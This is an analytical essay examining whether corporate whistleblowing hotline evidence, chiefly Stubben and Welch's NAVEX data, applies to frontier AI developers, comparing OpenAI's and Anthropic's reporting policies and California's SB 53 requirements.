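# Does Evidence on Corporate Whistleblowing Hotlines Apply to Frontier AI Developers?

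## How hotlines work and how AI developers differ from the companies studied

A whistleblowing hotline is a formal channel for staff to report concerns about their employer, by name or anonymously. The employer usually pays an outside company to run the platform, so that a report does not have to pass through the reporter's own manager. Many reports arrive through a web form rather than by phone. Public companies in the United States have had to offer such a channel since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The requirement covers complaints about accounting, but companies accept reports on almost anything, from harassment to safety hazards.

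Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They have also adopted hotlines and extended them to cover concerns about the safety of their models. Most of the evidence on whether hotlines work comes from other companies. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), for example, uses reports to more than 1,000 listed American firms, and most of those reports concerned human resources.

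### One report, from submission to closure

In a typical case, a purchasing clerk might notice that her manager keeps approving invoices from a firm his brother owns. From home, she fills in a form on the hotline's website with what happened, who took part, how she found out, how long it has gone on, and whether senior people know. She can choose whether to give her name. The platform issues her a case number and password, which let her log in later and answer the investigator's questions, even if she stays anonymous.

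Someone in the compliance or legal department opens the report, files it under conflicts of interest, makes sure that the manager will not see it, and hands it to an investigator. The investigator pulls the invoices, looks up who owns the supplier and interviews a few people. If he finds both that the events took place and that they broke a rule, the report counts as substantiated. The company then disciplines the manager, or tightens its approval procedure, or does neither, and the compliance officer closes the case. The company may tell the clerk little more than that the review is over.

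She could have gone to another manager in person. Stubben and Welch give three reasons why some people will report only if they can stay anonymous: the supervisor may be part of the problem, they may not want their name tied to the consequences, or they may fear retaliation. Retaliation means any harm that an employer or colleague does to someone for reporting, from dismissal to exclusion from meetings. Exclusion is worse at an AI developer than it sounds, because a researcher who is no longer invited to a project's meetings loses the work and can no longer see whatever was worrying her.

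### Anonymity and confidentiality

Companies often promise reporters both anonymity, which means no one knows who reported, and confidentiality, which means a few people know but keep it to themselves.

Even if the platform removes every name and technical trace from an anonymous report, a reader may still work out who wrote it if only someone in a particular meeting could have known the details. The people who could plausibly have written the report make up its anonymity set, and a set of 400 hides the writer far better than a set of four. Confidentiality fails when a recipient gossips, a senior executive asks who made the report and gets an answer, or a court orders disclosure.

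When a report is confidential rather than anonymous, the investigator knows the source and can ask them hard technical questions, look at the same logs and judge how far their expertise reaches. So when so few people could have made a report that its details will identify the reporter, a promise of confidentiality from someone outside the reporter's management line may be worth more than a promise of anonymity.

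### The reporting chain and the five supposed differences

A hotline depends on a reporting chain of five steps. Someone notices a problem, judges it worth reporting and reports it; the recipient understands the report; and someone with authority acts on it. If any step fails, the hotline does not get the problem addressed. Five features supposedly distinguish AI developers from the corporations in the research, and they do not all weaken the same step.

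The most fundamental difference is that the concerns at AI developers are contested technical concerns, meaning worries about safety on which informed colleagues can disagree in good faith, often about conduct that may break no law or policy. An investigator can settle the clerk's complaint by checking the supplier's ownership records. An engineer at an AI developer might believe that her team stopped a test for dangerous capabilities too early to learn anything from it. Everyone would agree on when the test stopped, but whether stopping it was wrong depends on the developer's safety framework, which is its written commitments on testing for severe risks and on the safeguards it will apply.

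Those documents leave developers a lot of discretion. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most of the companies hedged major steps such as pausing development with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it was unclear who had the final decision. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. California's SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The scores measure only what the frameworks say, and a developer may well do more than it has written down. But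 an investigator needs a written rule to find a breach, so he could confirm every fact in the engineer's report and still close it as unsubstantiated.

Hotlines should therefore work less well at three steps when a concern is contested. The engineer may doubt her own judgment when good colleagues disagree, a compliance officer cannot understand the argument without help, and no clear rule requires anyone to act.

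Few people at an AI developer are in a position to report a given safety problem, and their colleagues can identify them. This mainly affects the reporting step.

Staff also hold large equity stakes, which they may fear losing or seeing fall in value. OpenAI's British arm spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025, or about £2.3 million each, mostly in salaries and share awards (Ingham, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, 2026). That average can hide large differences between staff. Equity should affect reporting most, by discouraging it, and judging somewhat, since people are slow to recognize a danger when mentioning it would cost them a lot of money. It may also slow action, because the executives who receive the report own shares too.

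Loyalty to the mission is harder to assess because it could either encourage or discourage reporting. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". An employee who took the job for that reason may report a lapse because safety is the point of the company. She may also keep quiet because she thinks a scandal would give a less careful rival the lead. Either way, her loyalty affects how she judges the lapse and whether she reports it.

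Finally, developers closely guard their unreleased models and training methods. This secrecy can keep people outside a project from noticing a problem, discourage people from reporting through an outside platform, and make a report harder to understand if the investigator lacks access to the evidence. However, in November 2026 OpenAI announced that assessors from four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover discussions with employees.

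### Are AI developers small?

Frontier developers are no longer small by headcount, though people often describe them that way. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to unnamed Financial Times sources cited by Tetley (2026). Anthropic had about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to its registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). It had roughly 940 at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of its current staff joined after that. The workforce-data firm Revelio Labs estimates in *How many employees work at DeepMind?* that Google DeepMind had 4,013 employees in March 2026; its estimate for 2023 was 1,917.

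No separate current figure is available for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and went public that June, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

None of this solves the problem of few potential reporters, which depends on how many people know about an issue rather than how many the company employs. Suppose six people ran the test that the engineer thinks ended too soon, and one of them ordered the stop. An anonymous report about it could plausibly have come from any of the other five, whether the company employs 500 people or 5,000. If those five had already argued about the decision in a meeting, their views would be known, and only one of them might be a plausible source.

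Anonymous reporters can be easy to identify at ordinary companies too. A complaint about an insult at a four-person meeting has at most three likely authors, excluding the person who gave the insult. AI developers differ from retailers only in degree, and the difference depends on the kind of report. Many people may see a blocked fire exit, but only a few will know that someone left out an unfavorable test result, so whoever reports the omission is easier to identify.

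A problem is less likely to be reported when few people see it, even if nobody tries to identify the witnesses. If 50 people see a problem and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 92%, compared with about 19% for four people. The true gap is probably narrower, because colleagues do not decide independently and each of 50 witnesses may leave the reporting to somebody else.

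The developers have also become more like the companies in the research because more of them are now listed or owned by listed companies. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which is listed, and xAI now belongs to another listed company. OpenAI was still preparing to list in December, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026). Listed companies have a legal duty to run a hotline that private laboratories don't have, so this difference between the developers and the companies studied has nearly disappeared. However, the duty concerns accounting complaints, so it guarantees that a channel exists but not that it can handle a dispute over test design well.

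Going public also changes the equity question, since staff can begin to sell their shares. Dina reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026) that Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of theirs on the first day of trading. The value of most of their holding still depended on the company after that day.

### When a finding carries over

A result from one group of organisations transfers to another when whatever produced it is also present in the second group and nothing there cancels it.

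Suppose researchers find that staff at a supermarket chain report more theft when they can do so anonymously, because managers can't tell which of several hundred shelf-stackers reported it. An AI developer could use the same software and still not give employees that protection if only five people knew about the test being reported. Or suppose that a prompt, specific reply from the investigator makes people more willing to report again. Engineers at an AI developer could respond the same way, but a rule against discussing an unreleased model outside its project team could prevent the investigator from giving such a reply.

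Surface resemblance is a poor guide to whether the corporate findings apply to an AI developer. A developer can look nothing like a supermarket and still share the feature that explained the result there, such as an ill-tempered boss whom everybody fears. Much also depends on the subject of the report. People at AI developers harass one another and falsify expenses, as people do elsewhere, and the corporate findings should mostly apply to reports of that conduct. It is less clear that they apply to cases like that of the engineer and her test.

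A small calculation, using only invented numbers, shows why one favourable difference may not be enough. It treats judging and reporting as one step.

| Step | Corporation | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the problem | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Someone who noticed it reports it | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| The recipient understands the report | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Someone with authority acts | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| All four happen | 0.096 | 0.036 |

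Each figure is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones happened, so the figures can be multiplied. About ten in a hundred problems lead to action in the corporation, compared with fewer than four in the developer. The developer's expert staff nearly always notice problems, but this does not make up for the weaker later steps, since even perfect noticing would raise the result only to 0.040. Doubling the reporting figure to 0.4, say through better protection against retaliation, would raise the result to 0.072, still below the corporation's. Doubling the understanding figure as well, by having a technical expert receive the reports, would raise it to 0.144.

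The 0.9 for noticing may itself be too high. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and experts cannot notice problems in work they have no time to read. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which may recover some of the loss, but if noticing fell to 0.5, the developer's total would drop to 0.020.

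The steps also affect one another. If fear stops everyone except people with overwhelming evidence from reporting, the developer will receive fewer reports, but they will be easier to understand. With reporting at 0.1 and understanding at 0.8, the developer's total is again 0.036, from half as many reports.

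## Corporate hotline records and what they measure

Real hotline records cannot replace all of the invented numbers used above, because they leave out problems that nobody reported. They show how often people report, what they report about, and whether companies that receive more reports get into less trouble afterwards. The accounting professors Stubben and Welch published the first academic study of those questions. NAVEX Global, the largest provider of hotline platforms, gave them access to nearly two million reports, and they compared the number each company received with its later fines and lawsuits.

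For each report they could see the type of problem, whether the reporter gave a name, how the reporter had learned of the problem, how long it had gone on, and whether managers allegedly knew about it or took part. They could also see how often managers opened the report, how long the review took and how it ended. They had no access to the text that reporters typed, or to anything that identified the people involved, so they would have seen the engineer's complaint about her test as a category code and a few dates. They could tell that a company had closed a safety report after a month, for example, but not whether the danger was real or whether the investigator had understood it.

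All of the companies were NAVEX customers, so the study compares companies that used their hotlines a lot with companies that hardly used them. It cannot show what happens to a company without a hotline. This limitation matters little for AI developers, which already have hotlines and need to know whether the reports do any good.

### What people report

The reports broke down by subject as follows.

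| Subject | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Human resources, such as discrimination and harassment | 54.9% |
| Business integrity, such as bribery, conflicts of interest and falsified records | 15.7% |
| Misuse of company assets | 11.8% |
| Workplace safety | 8.1% |
| Accounting and finance | 0.7% |
| Not classified | 8.7% |

Congress required hotlines to collect accounting complaints, but these turned out to be the rarest kind of report. They made up 0.7% of just under two million reports from just over 1,000 companies, an average of fewer than 14 per company over the whole period. Technical warnings at an AI developer would probably be rare too, since both kinds of report require specialist knowledge and access that most staff lack.

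A compliance officer would have no obvious category for such a warning. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) lists the 24 problem types that the company now uses. "Workplace safety" mostly covers injuries to staff. The closest match is product quality and safety, which accounted for 0.69% of reports in 2025. The officer could also choose "Other", where NAVEX has put complaints about office snacks and feral cats in the parking lot. The label often determines who investigates, so a report about a skipped test for dangerous capabilities could easily go to somebody who spends most of the week on harassment cases.

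Rare reports can still get attention. Managers reviewed accounting reports, retaliation reports and reports that implicated management more often than human resources complaints, according to a summary of the study in Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*. This is one of the more encouraging findings for AI developers, because companies seem to give more attention to reports they recognize as serious, even when they receive many routine complaints.

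Companies can also respond to reports with hostility. Audit Analytics reports that staff at MiMedx told corporate officials in November 2016 that the company was booking revenue illegally through "channel stuffing", which usually means shipping customers more than they need so that sales appear early. MiMedx denied it and sued two employees. An internal investigation later found misconduct and concluded that the company had to restate its accounts. MiMedx fought its staff even though accounting rules supported their complaint. An engineer at an AI developer who complained that a test ended too soon would have less support for the complaint.

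The share of hotline reports about accounting fell after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which offered people money for reporting securities violations to the regulator. In Constantine Cannon's *Interview with George Washington University Professor Kyle Welch* (2019), Welch said that the number of these reports dipped too. If an attractive outside channel for AI safety concerns appeared, a developer's hotline might likewise receive fewer technical reports, and its total volume would barely change because most reports concern other matters.

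### Report volume, fines and lawsuits

Stubben and Welch's main result is that companies with more internal reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits, meaning lawsuits large enough to matter to investors. The data on fines came from the Corporate Research Project of Good Jobs First, which is separate from NAVEX, so the result does not depend on NAVEX's own record of its customers' outcomes.

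The percentages people usually quote come from a 2018 working paper with the same title. Its sample was smaller, at a little over 900 companies, and it measured hotline use by the number of reports, how much information reporters gave, and how often managers looked at it. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, the researchers' own summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that an increase in use of one standard deviation was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% less in total settlements the following year. Over three years, the figures were 6.9% and 20.4%. A company one standard deviation above average uses its hotline more than roughly five in six others do.

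Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* gives the one-year figures as 3.8% and 9.1%, evidently from another draft. The difference is trivial, but it shows that the estimates were provisional. The 2020 article covers more companies and states its main result for report volume, so the working paper's percentages should not be attributed to it.

The effect is modest for the number of lawsuits and larger for settlement amounts. At face value, the three-year figures imply that a company that would otherwise expect ten pending lawsuits would have 9.3, and one that would otherwise pay $100 million in settlements would pay just under $80 million. One would expect slightly fewer but cheaper lawsuits if reports mainly help managers catch problems before they grow.

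### Do the reports prevent the lawsuits?

Well-run companies may receive more hotline reports and face fewer lawsuits even if nobody reads the reports, because managers who tell staff about the hotline also pay people correctly, train supervisors and maintain machinery.

This explanation fits the working paper's finding that the companies that used their hotlines most were older and more profitable. Welch told Financial Advisor, in *Whistleblowing Can Signal That Your Firm Is Doing Something Right*, that larger and more profitable firms "have more resources to throw at better governance", including hotlines.

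Welch and Stubben tried to deal with the problem by restricting the study largely to listed companies, so that they could use public data to control for other differences, including year, industry and size. In the Constantine Cannon interview, Welch illustrated the need for controls with the example that people with bigger feet seem cleverer until one remembers that children have small feet. Such controls remove only differences that researchers can measure. Good management is hard to measure, so differences in it could easily remain.

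They also looked at fines and lawsuits in the years after the reports, which makes it less likely that the lawsuits drove the reporting. But well-run companies tend to stay well run, so the timing does little to rule out the rival explanation. Even comparing a company with its own past would leave some doubt. A new general counsel might promote the hotline and settle old disputes in the same year, and the hotline would then appear responsible for the effects of both.

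The working paper also checked whether companies with more internal reports had more complaints made to regulators, as would be expected if heavy hotline use were a symptom of serious wrongdoing. It found no evidence that they did, which counts against that explanation. But this check cannot distinguish the effect of a useful hotline from that of good management, since either would lead fewer people to complain to regulators.

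The contents of reports provide the best evidence that the reports themselves do some good. In *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing*, Welch and Stubben (2020) found that secondhand reports and reports with few details were especially useful in avoiding litigation and fines. Management was 48% more likely to substantiate a secondhand report than a firsthand one, according to Corporate Board Member's *When Lack Of A Red Flag Is A Red Flag*. Welch suggested that this may be because people with direct knowledge are too afraid to come forward, or because people only report something secondhand when it is serious. Many firsthand reports are about minor matters, such as a broken thermostat.

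If reports were only a sign of a pleasant culture, it would be odd for their usefulness to depend on their source. But people may be readier to report a problem that isn't their own in a company they trust, so the management explanation could still be right. The finding is useful to an AI developer either way. An engineer on a neighbouring team who has heard that a test went badly is harder to identify than the six people who ran it, and a compliance officer should not dismiss her report as hearsay. Sparse reports are more of a problem. Welch and Stubben explain that people who file them often want a conversation before they commit themselves, and that 71.5% of reporters give their names, so the investigator can talk to them. If a sparse report about a model evaluation is anonymous, the investigator may have no way to learn more except through the platform's message box, and NAVEX puts the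 median share of anonymous reporters who ever return to the system at 31%.

Welch told Constantine Cannon that economists want random assignment or something close to it, which his research lacked, and that he hoped to use differences between countries' regulations to get closer. He also said that fines fell by more than $5 million to $6 million between the least active tenth of companies and the next tenth, controlling for year and industry. But the bottom tenth probably includes companies that installed a hotline to satisfy the law and never mentioned it to staff again. Such companies are likely to be careless about other things too, so the rival explanation is most plausible for this group.

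There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because more wrongdoing should produce both more reports and more lawsuits, which would make hotlines look worse than they are. Stubben and Welch still found that more reports were associated with fewer lawsuits, so the real benefit could be larger than it appears. The study is therefore good evidence that executives should not be alarmed by a high number of reports, but much weaker evidence that an AI developer would prevent anything by collecting more of them.

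### Fines and lawsuits as measures of safety

Even if the reports do prevent fines and lawsuits, these measures fit the engineer's test badly. A fine requires a broken rule, and a lawsuit usually requires someone who can show harm. That makes them reasonable measures for harassment, unpaid overtime or bribery, where most of the damage eventually leads someone to hire a lawyer. But if the model turns out to be harmless, nobody sues, and the decision to stop the test early looks fine in the data even if it was reckless.

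Fines are also too small to make much difference in a study that uses their total value as its outcome. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion by August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in 智东西's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026). At that rate, the maximum fine of $1 million under California's SB 53 is about 13 minutes of revenue.

The worst harms are too rare for anyone to measure whether hotlines prevent them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each developer has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that a good hotline cuts this to 0.5%. That would be an enormous benefit. Yet the chance that ten developers would go five years without a catastrophe is about 61% without good hotlines and about 78% with them. Because that result is the most likely one either way, it would be almost no evidence of whether the hotlines had worked. In their working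 paper, Stubben and Welch could detect effects of a few percent because lawsuits are common and they had data on more than 900 companies.

Fines and lawsuits may also fall for reasons unrelated to safety. A company that learns of a complaint early can settle with the person who made it, or prepare its legal defence, without fixing the cause. Stubben and Welch note that managers may instead see a hotline as a liability, because opponents in a lawsuit could demand its records. A developer that cares mainly about legal exposure might therefore want fewer written reports of technical doubts, even if those reports made its models safer.

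Substantiation may be a better measure because it reflects whether the reporter was right, but the rate varies greatly with the subject of the report. NAVEX counts a report as substantiated if the investigation finds it wholly or partly correct, and leaves out cases with too little information to decide. The median company substantiated 44% of its reports in 2025.

| Type of report | Share substantiated, all companies, 2025 |
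|---|---|
| Imminent threat to a person, animals or property | 83% |
| Misuse of assets | 74% |
| Product quality and safety | 69% |
| Accounting, auditing and financial reporting | 46% |
| Discrimination | 32% |
| Retaliation | 16% |

The subjects at the top tend to be ones an investigator can check directly, but discrimination and retaliation cases usually depend on motive. Everyone may agree that a manager gave an employee a poor review and still disagree about why. Unfounded complaints could explain some of the gap, but I'd be surprised if they explained most of it.

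Contested technical concerns probably resemble discrimination complaints more than reports of a faulty product, because the dispute is over what the facts mean. A low substantiation rate would therefore be weak evidence that the reporters were wrong.

It would be more useful to record whether, after receiving a report, the developer reran the test, had an independent expert read the report, or changed a release decision. Hotline vendors don't collect these as standard outcomes.

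### Companies that use their hotlines least

Stubben and Welch (2018), writing in the Harvard Business Review, found lower hotline use at companies that were growing fast, had governance rules that protect managers from shareholders, or showed signs of misstated earnings.

The leading AI developers are growing fast. OpenAI's annualised revenue nearly doubled between the end of 2025 and August 2026, and most of Anthropic's staff have been there for less than two years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, but its workforce is still new. Growth probably holds down reporting because recent hires may not know about the hotline or have seen a colleague use it safely, and because the compliance team is still catching up with the size of the company. A developer could work on all of these problems, whatever effect employees'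 shares have on their willingness to report.

It is harder to say whether managers are protected from shareholders. The researchers used an index of provisions that entrench management. Welch's examples were poison pills, which deter takeovers, and golden parachutes, which pay executives generously if they lose their jobs. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters that go to stockholders and is held by a company the co-founders organised. That looks like entrenchment, but the filing also describes a trust that has general authority to elect a majority of the board and whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. The index was not designed to score this combination. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. That would make the trust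 a weaker check on the founders, but it would also give staff some unusual leverage.

The earnings finding concerns discretionary accruals, which are accounting estimates that managers have some freedom to adjust. The paper suggests two explanations: managers who manipulate earnings may choose not to promote the hotline, or an active hotline may stop them from manipulating earnings. There is no particular reason to attribute this behavior to AI developers. The worrying equivalent would be a developer that slants its test results and therefore discourages reports.

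Growth alone would lead us to expect OpenAI and Anthropic to receive fewer reports per employee than an older company of the same size. This applies less to Google DeepMind because its parent company is much older. But the pattern is an average over many companies, and a fast-growing developer with an energetic compliance team could easily be an exception.

### How much one year's count can show

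Companies often judge their hotlines by counting reports. *Building a Best-in-Class Whistleblower Hotline Program*, by ACFE and The IIA, surveyed fraud examiners and internal auditors. Among the executives and directors who responded, 66% said their organisation used the number of complaints as a measure, and 47% said it used the share substantiated or investigated. Only 39% of hotline programs underwent formal audits. Some executives told Stubben and Welch that their goal was to have no reports, which a company can achieve by not publicising its hotline.

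The usual benchmark for hotline reporting comes from NAVEX. The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, up from 1.57 in each of the two years before. The 2025 figure is based on 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees in total. Rates varied widely among them. About one in six received fewer than 0.5 reports per 100 employees, and one in ten received more than about 13.6.

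Reporting rates depend heavily on what an organisation counts as a report. Organisations that counted only the phone line and web form had a median of 1.06 reports per 100 employees, compared with 2.36 for those that also logged concerns raised by email or in person. The median was above 3 for organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees and roughly 0.9 to 1.4 for larger ones. Part of that difference arises because NAVEX leaves out any organisation with fewer than ten reports in the year. A company with 200 employees therefore needs at least 5 reports per 100 employees to be included, while a company with 5,000 needs only 0.2.

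At the overall median, a developer with 5,000 staff would expect 82.5 reports a year. If it received the same mix of reports as Stubben and Welch's companies, about 45 would concern human resources. If one report in fifty were a technical safety concern, the developer would expect 1.65 of those a year. Assuming reports arrive independently and at a steady rate (a Poisson distribution), the chance of receiving none in a year is *e*<sup>−1.65</sup>, or 19%. If the true rate doubled, the chance would still be about 4%.

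The share of one in fifty is only a guess, and the results are worse with other reasonable assumptions.

| Reports per 100 staff | Share that are technical | Expected technical reports | Chance of none | Chance of none if the true rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 | 2% | 1.65 | 19% | 4% |
| 1.06 | 2% | 1.06 | 35% | 12% |
| 1.65 | 0.69% | 0.57 | 57% | 32% |

The middle row is probably the fairest for a developer of this size that counts only reports from its phone line and web form. The bottom row uses the share of reports that NAVEX classifies under product quality and safety.

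A year without technical reports is therefore weak evidence that staff have no technical concerns, or that they are too scared to raise them. A year with many isn't much more informative. With 1.65 expected, the developer would need at least five technical reports before the probability of getting that many by chance fell below 5%. If the true rate had doubled, it would receive five or more only about 24% of the time. The doubling would also be hard to detect in the total number of reports, because it would raise the expected total only from 82.5 to about 84, well within ordinary yearly variation.

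Real reports also come in clusters. One alarming decision might prompt four people on the same team to file reports, and then no one might file another for two years. Clustering makes the counts vary more than the calculation assumes, and makes years without reports more common.

Even a clear rise in reports could mean either that there are more problems or that staff report a larger share of them. A developer that has 100 problems and learns of 2% of them receives as many reports as one that has 50 problems and learns of 4%, though the second is in much better shape. Submitting test reports could at least show whether the channel works, and asking staff directly whether they had kept a concern to themselves would help estimate how much goes unreported.

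Pooling several years would reduce the noise, but under the same assumptions, the developer would need about six years of counts for a four-in-five chance of detecting a doubling. Anthropic has grown so fast that most of those counts would come from when it was a much smaller company.

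## What developers' reporting policies and the law provide

No frontier developer publishes hotline statistics like those NAVEX collects from its customers, so the public evidence about developers' channels is almost all written rules. OpenAI was the first to publish its policy, in October 2024, after an outcry over its non-disparagement agreements with departing staff. Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy that covers only one kind of concern.

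The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, campaigns for the other developers to do the same. AIWI's *AI Companies* rated the transparency of six developers shortly before Anthropic published its policy. All six had disclosed that they had a policy, but only OpenAI had made its policy public, and none had released figures on reports, outcomes or retaliation. The ratings cover only disclosure, so a developer could score well with a bad policy.

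Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published their whistleblowing policies by late January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). A company can disclose that it has a policy while publishing only a generic promise not to retaliate and an email address. Outsiders cannot tell from such a disclosure who at Google DeepMind would read an engineer's report about a dangerous model, or whether that person could understand it. AIWI cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google's whistleblowing system in the bottom three, but this is weak evidence of how its AI laboratory would treat a technical warning.

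### Who may report, and who reads the report

The table compares the two published policies with the minimum that California requires of large developers under SB 53.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | SB 53 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees and board members, and apparently some research partners | Employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services | Employees responsible for the gravest risks |
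| About what | Suspected breaches of its safety framework | Misconduct, or any AI safety concern | Catastrophic dangers, and breaches of the law's transparency rules |
| Who receives it | A senior person the reporter chooses | Compliance; for misconduct, also a manager, HR, Legal or Security | Not specified, but the channel must allow anonymity |
| What the board sees | Quarterly updates | Cases that Compliance escalates | All reports and responses, every quarter |

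Anthropic's policy covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Employees who suspected fraud or harassment had to use other policies, which the company had not published. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), under the December version staff could report anonymously through NAVEX to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then co-founder Jared Kaplan. Reports about Kaplan went to the company's president.

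Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026. Staff can now raise a concern informally without triggering an investigation, and they can choose which senior person to report to. The board gets an update every quarter.

Talking informally with a senior person suits contested technical concerns. An engineer who thinks her team stopped a test too early may want to check whether she has missed something before accusing anyone. But she can't do this anonymously, and if the senior person talks her out of her concern, the board may never hear about it.

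A recipient like Kaplan can follow a technical argument, which helps at the step in the reporting chain where the engineer's report seemed most likely to fail. But he also has an obvious interest in finding that the company complied with a framework he oversees. OpenAI sends reports to a Compliance team, whose members have less at stake in any particular test but are less able to judge it.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) is 13 pages long, up from three in the 2024 version. Staff can report anonymously through the company's Integrity Line, and OpenAI says it cannot access metadata that might identify them. AIWI judged that the new policy at least partly adopted eight of the 13 changes it had recommended, though OpenAI told the group it had already begun the revision.

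### Investigation or review

OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from reports of AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking a law or a company policy, or endangering health and safety in the workplace. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that the company's models or products could harm customers, other people or society.

When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a rule. The reporter normally gets an update within 30 days. If the case involved retaliation or harassment, Compliance may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing it to ask whether anyone has retaliated. This procedure would work well for the purchasing clerk's complaint about her manager's brother.

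The engineer's report would take a different route. Compliance would discuss it with subject matter experts and try to determine whether the right people were making the decision with enough information. They might be satisfied and stop there, or they might refer the matter to senior executives, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI writes that this process "is not considered a formal investigation in nature". The deadlines appear only in the misconduct procedure. For a safety concern, OpenAI promises to follow up and to tell the person who raised it when the review has ended.

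The right people can have enough information and still make a bad decision. If the head of the engineer's team had the authority to stop the test and had read her objections, compliance could end the review, even if most experts outside the team would have kept the test running.

OpenAI explains the split by saying that these concerns take a lot of context to judge, so staff can often settle them best in the ordinary discussions around research and launches. It adds that colleagues can disagree in good faith, so some reporters will stay dissatisfied whatever the company does. OpenAI asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether their colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If so, according to the policy, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

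This position is sensible, and in some ways a review serves the engineer better than an investigation would. An investigator who found no broken rule might have to close the engineer's report as unsubstantiated, but Compliance can take it to the Safety Advisory Group without finding anyone at fault. The engineer may also find it easier to raise a doubt if that doesn't put her manager under investigation.

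AIWI welcomed the separate category for safety concerns but found gaps in how OpenAI handles them. It is unclear whether the experts come from inside or outside the company or how independent Compliance is of the executives and the legal department. A reporter who disagrees with the outcome has no stated right to appeal and no direct route to the board's committee.

The need for context is a reason to have experts read the report, but it does not justify these gaps, because experts can also work to a deadline and have someone else check their conclusions. An appeal matters more if the only people with enough context are the ones who made the decision. The US nuclear regulator, for example, allows appeals in its technical dissent process, a formal procedure for putting a professional disagreement before independent experts or senior decision makers.

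The boundary between misconduct and safety concerns is also unclear. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its safety framework, as an example of a safety concern, but it also counts intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. So if a manager skips a required test, that should lead to an investigation if it was deliberate but might not if the manager forgot. Compliance has to choose the procedure at the start, when it usually doesn't know what the manager intended.

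### What SB 53 requires

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, those that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to LawAI's clause-by-clause legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, such a developer must provide an anonymous internal channel for staff, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and give its directors a quarterly account of the reports and its responses.

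AIWI points out that OpenAI's policy mentions neither the monthly updates nor the quarterly reports. The law still binds OpenAI, and the company may well comply, but an employee who read only the policy would not know to expect them. Anonymous reporters also receive the updates only if they log back in, and the corporate records suggest that most never do.

The law guarantees the channel only to "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety. It might also include anyone in information security, because some thefts of a model's weights count as critical safety incidents. A narrow reading would cover only part of the safety team, and the courts may have to decide how to read the definition. Contractors are not covered, although developers often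 hire them to test models.

The engineer would very likely qualify because she runs tests for dangerous capabilities. A colleague in another department who had only heard about the test might not. Excluding such colleagues would be a drawback, since secondhand reports proved useful in the corporate records. OpenAI avoids this problem by letting all its staff use the Integrity Line.

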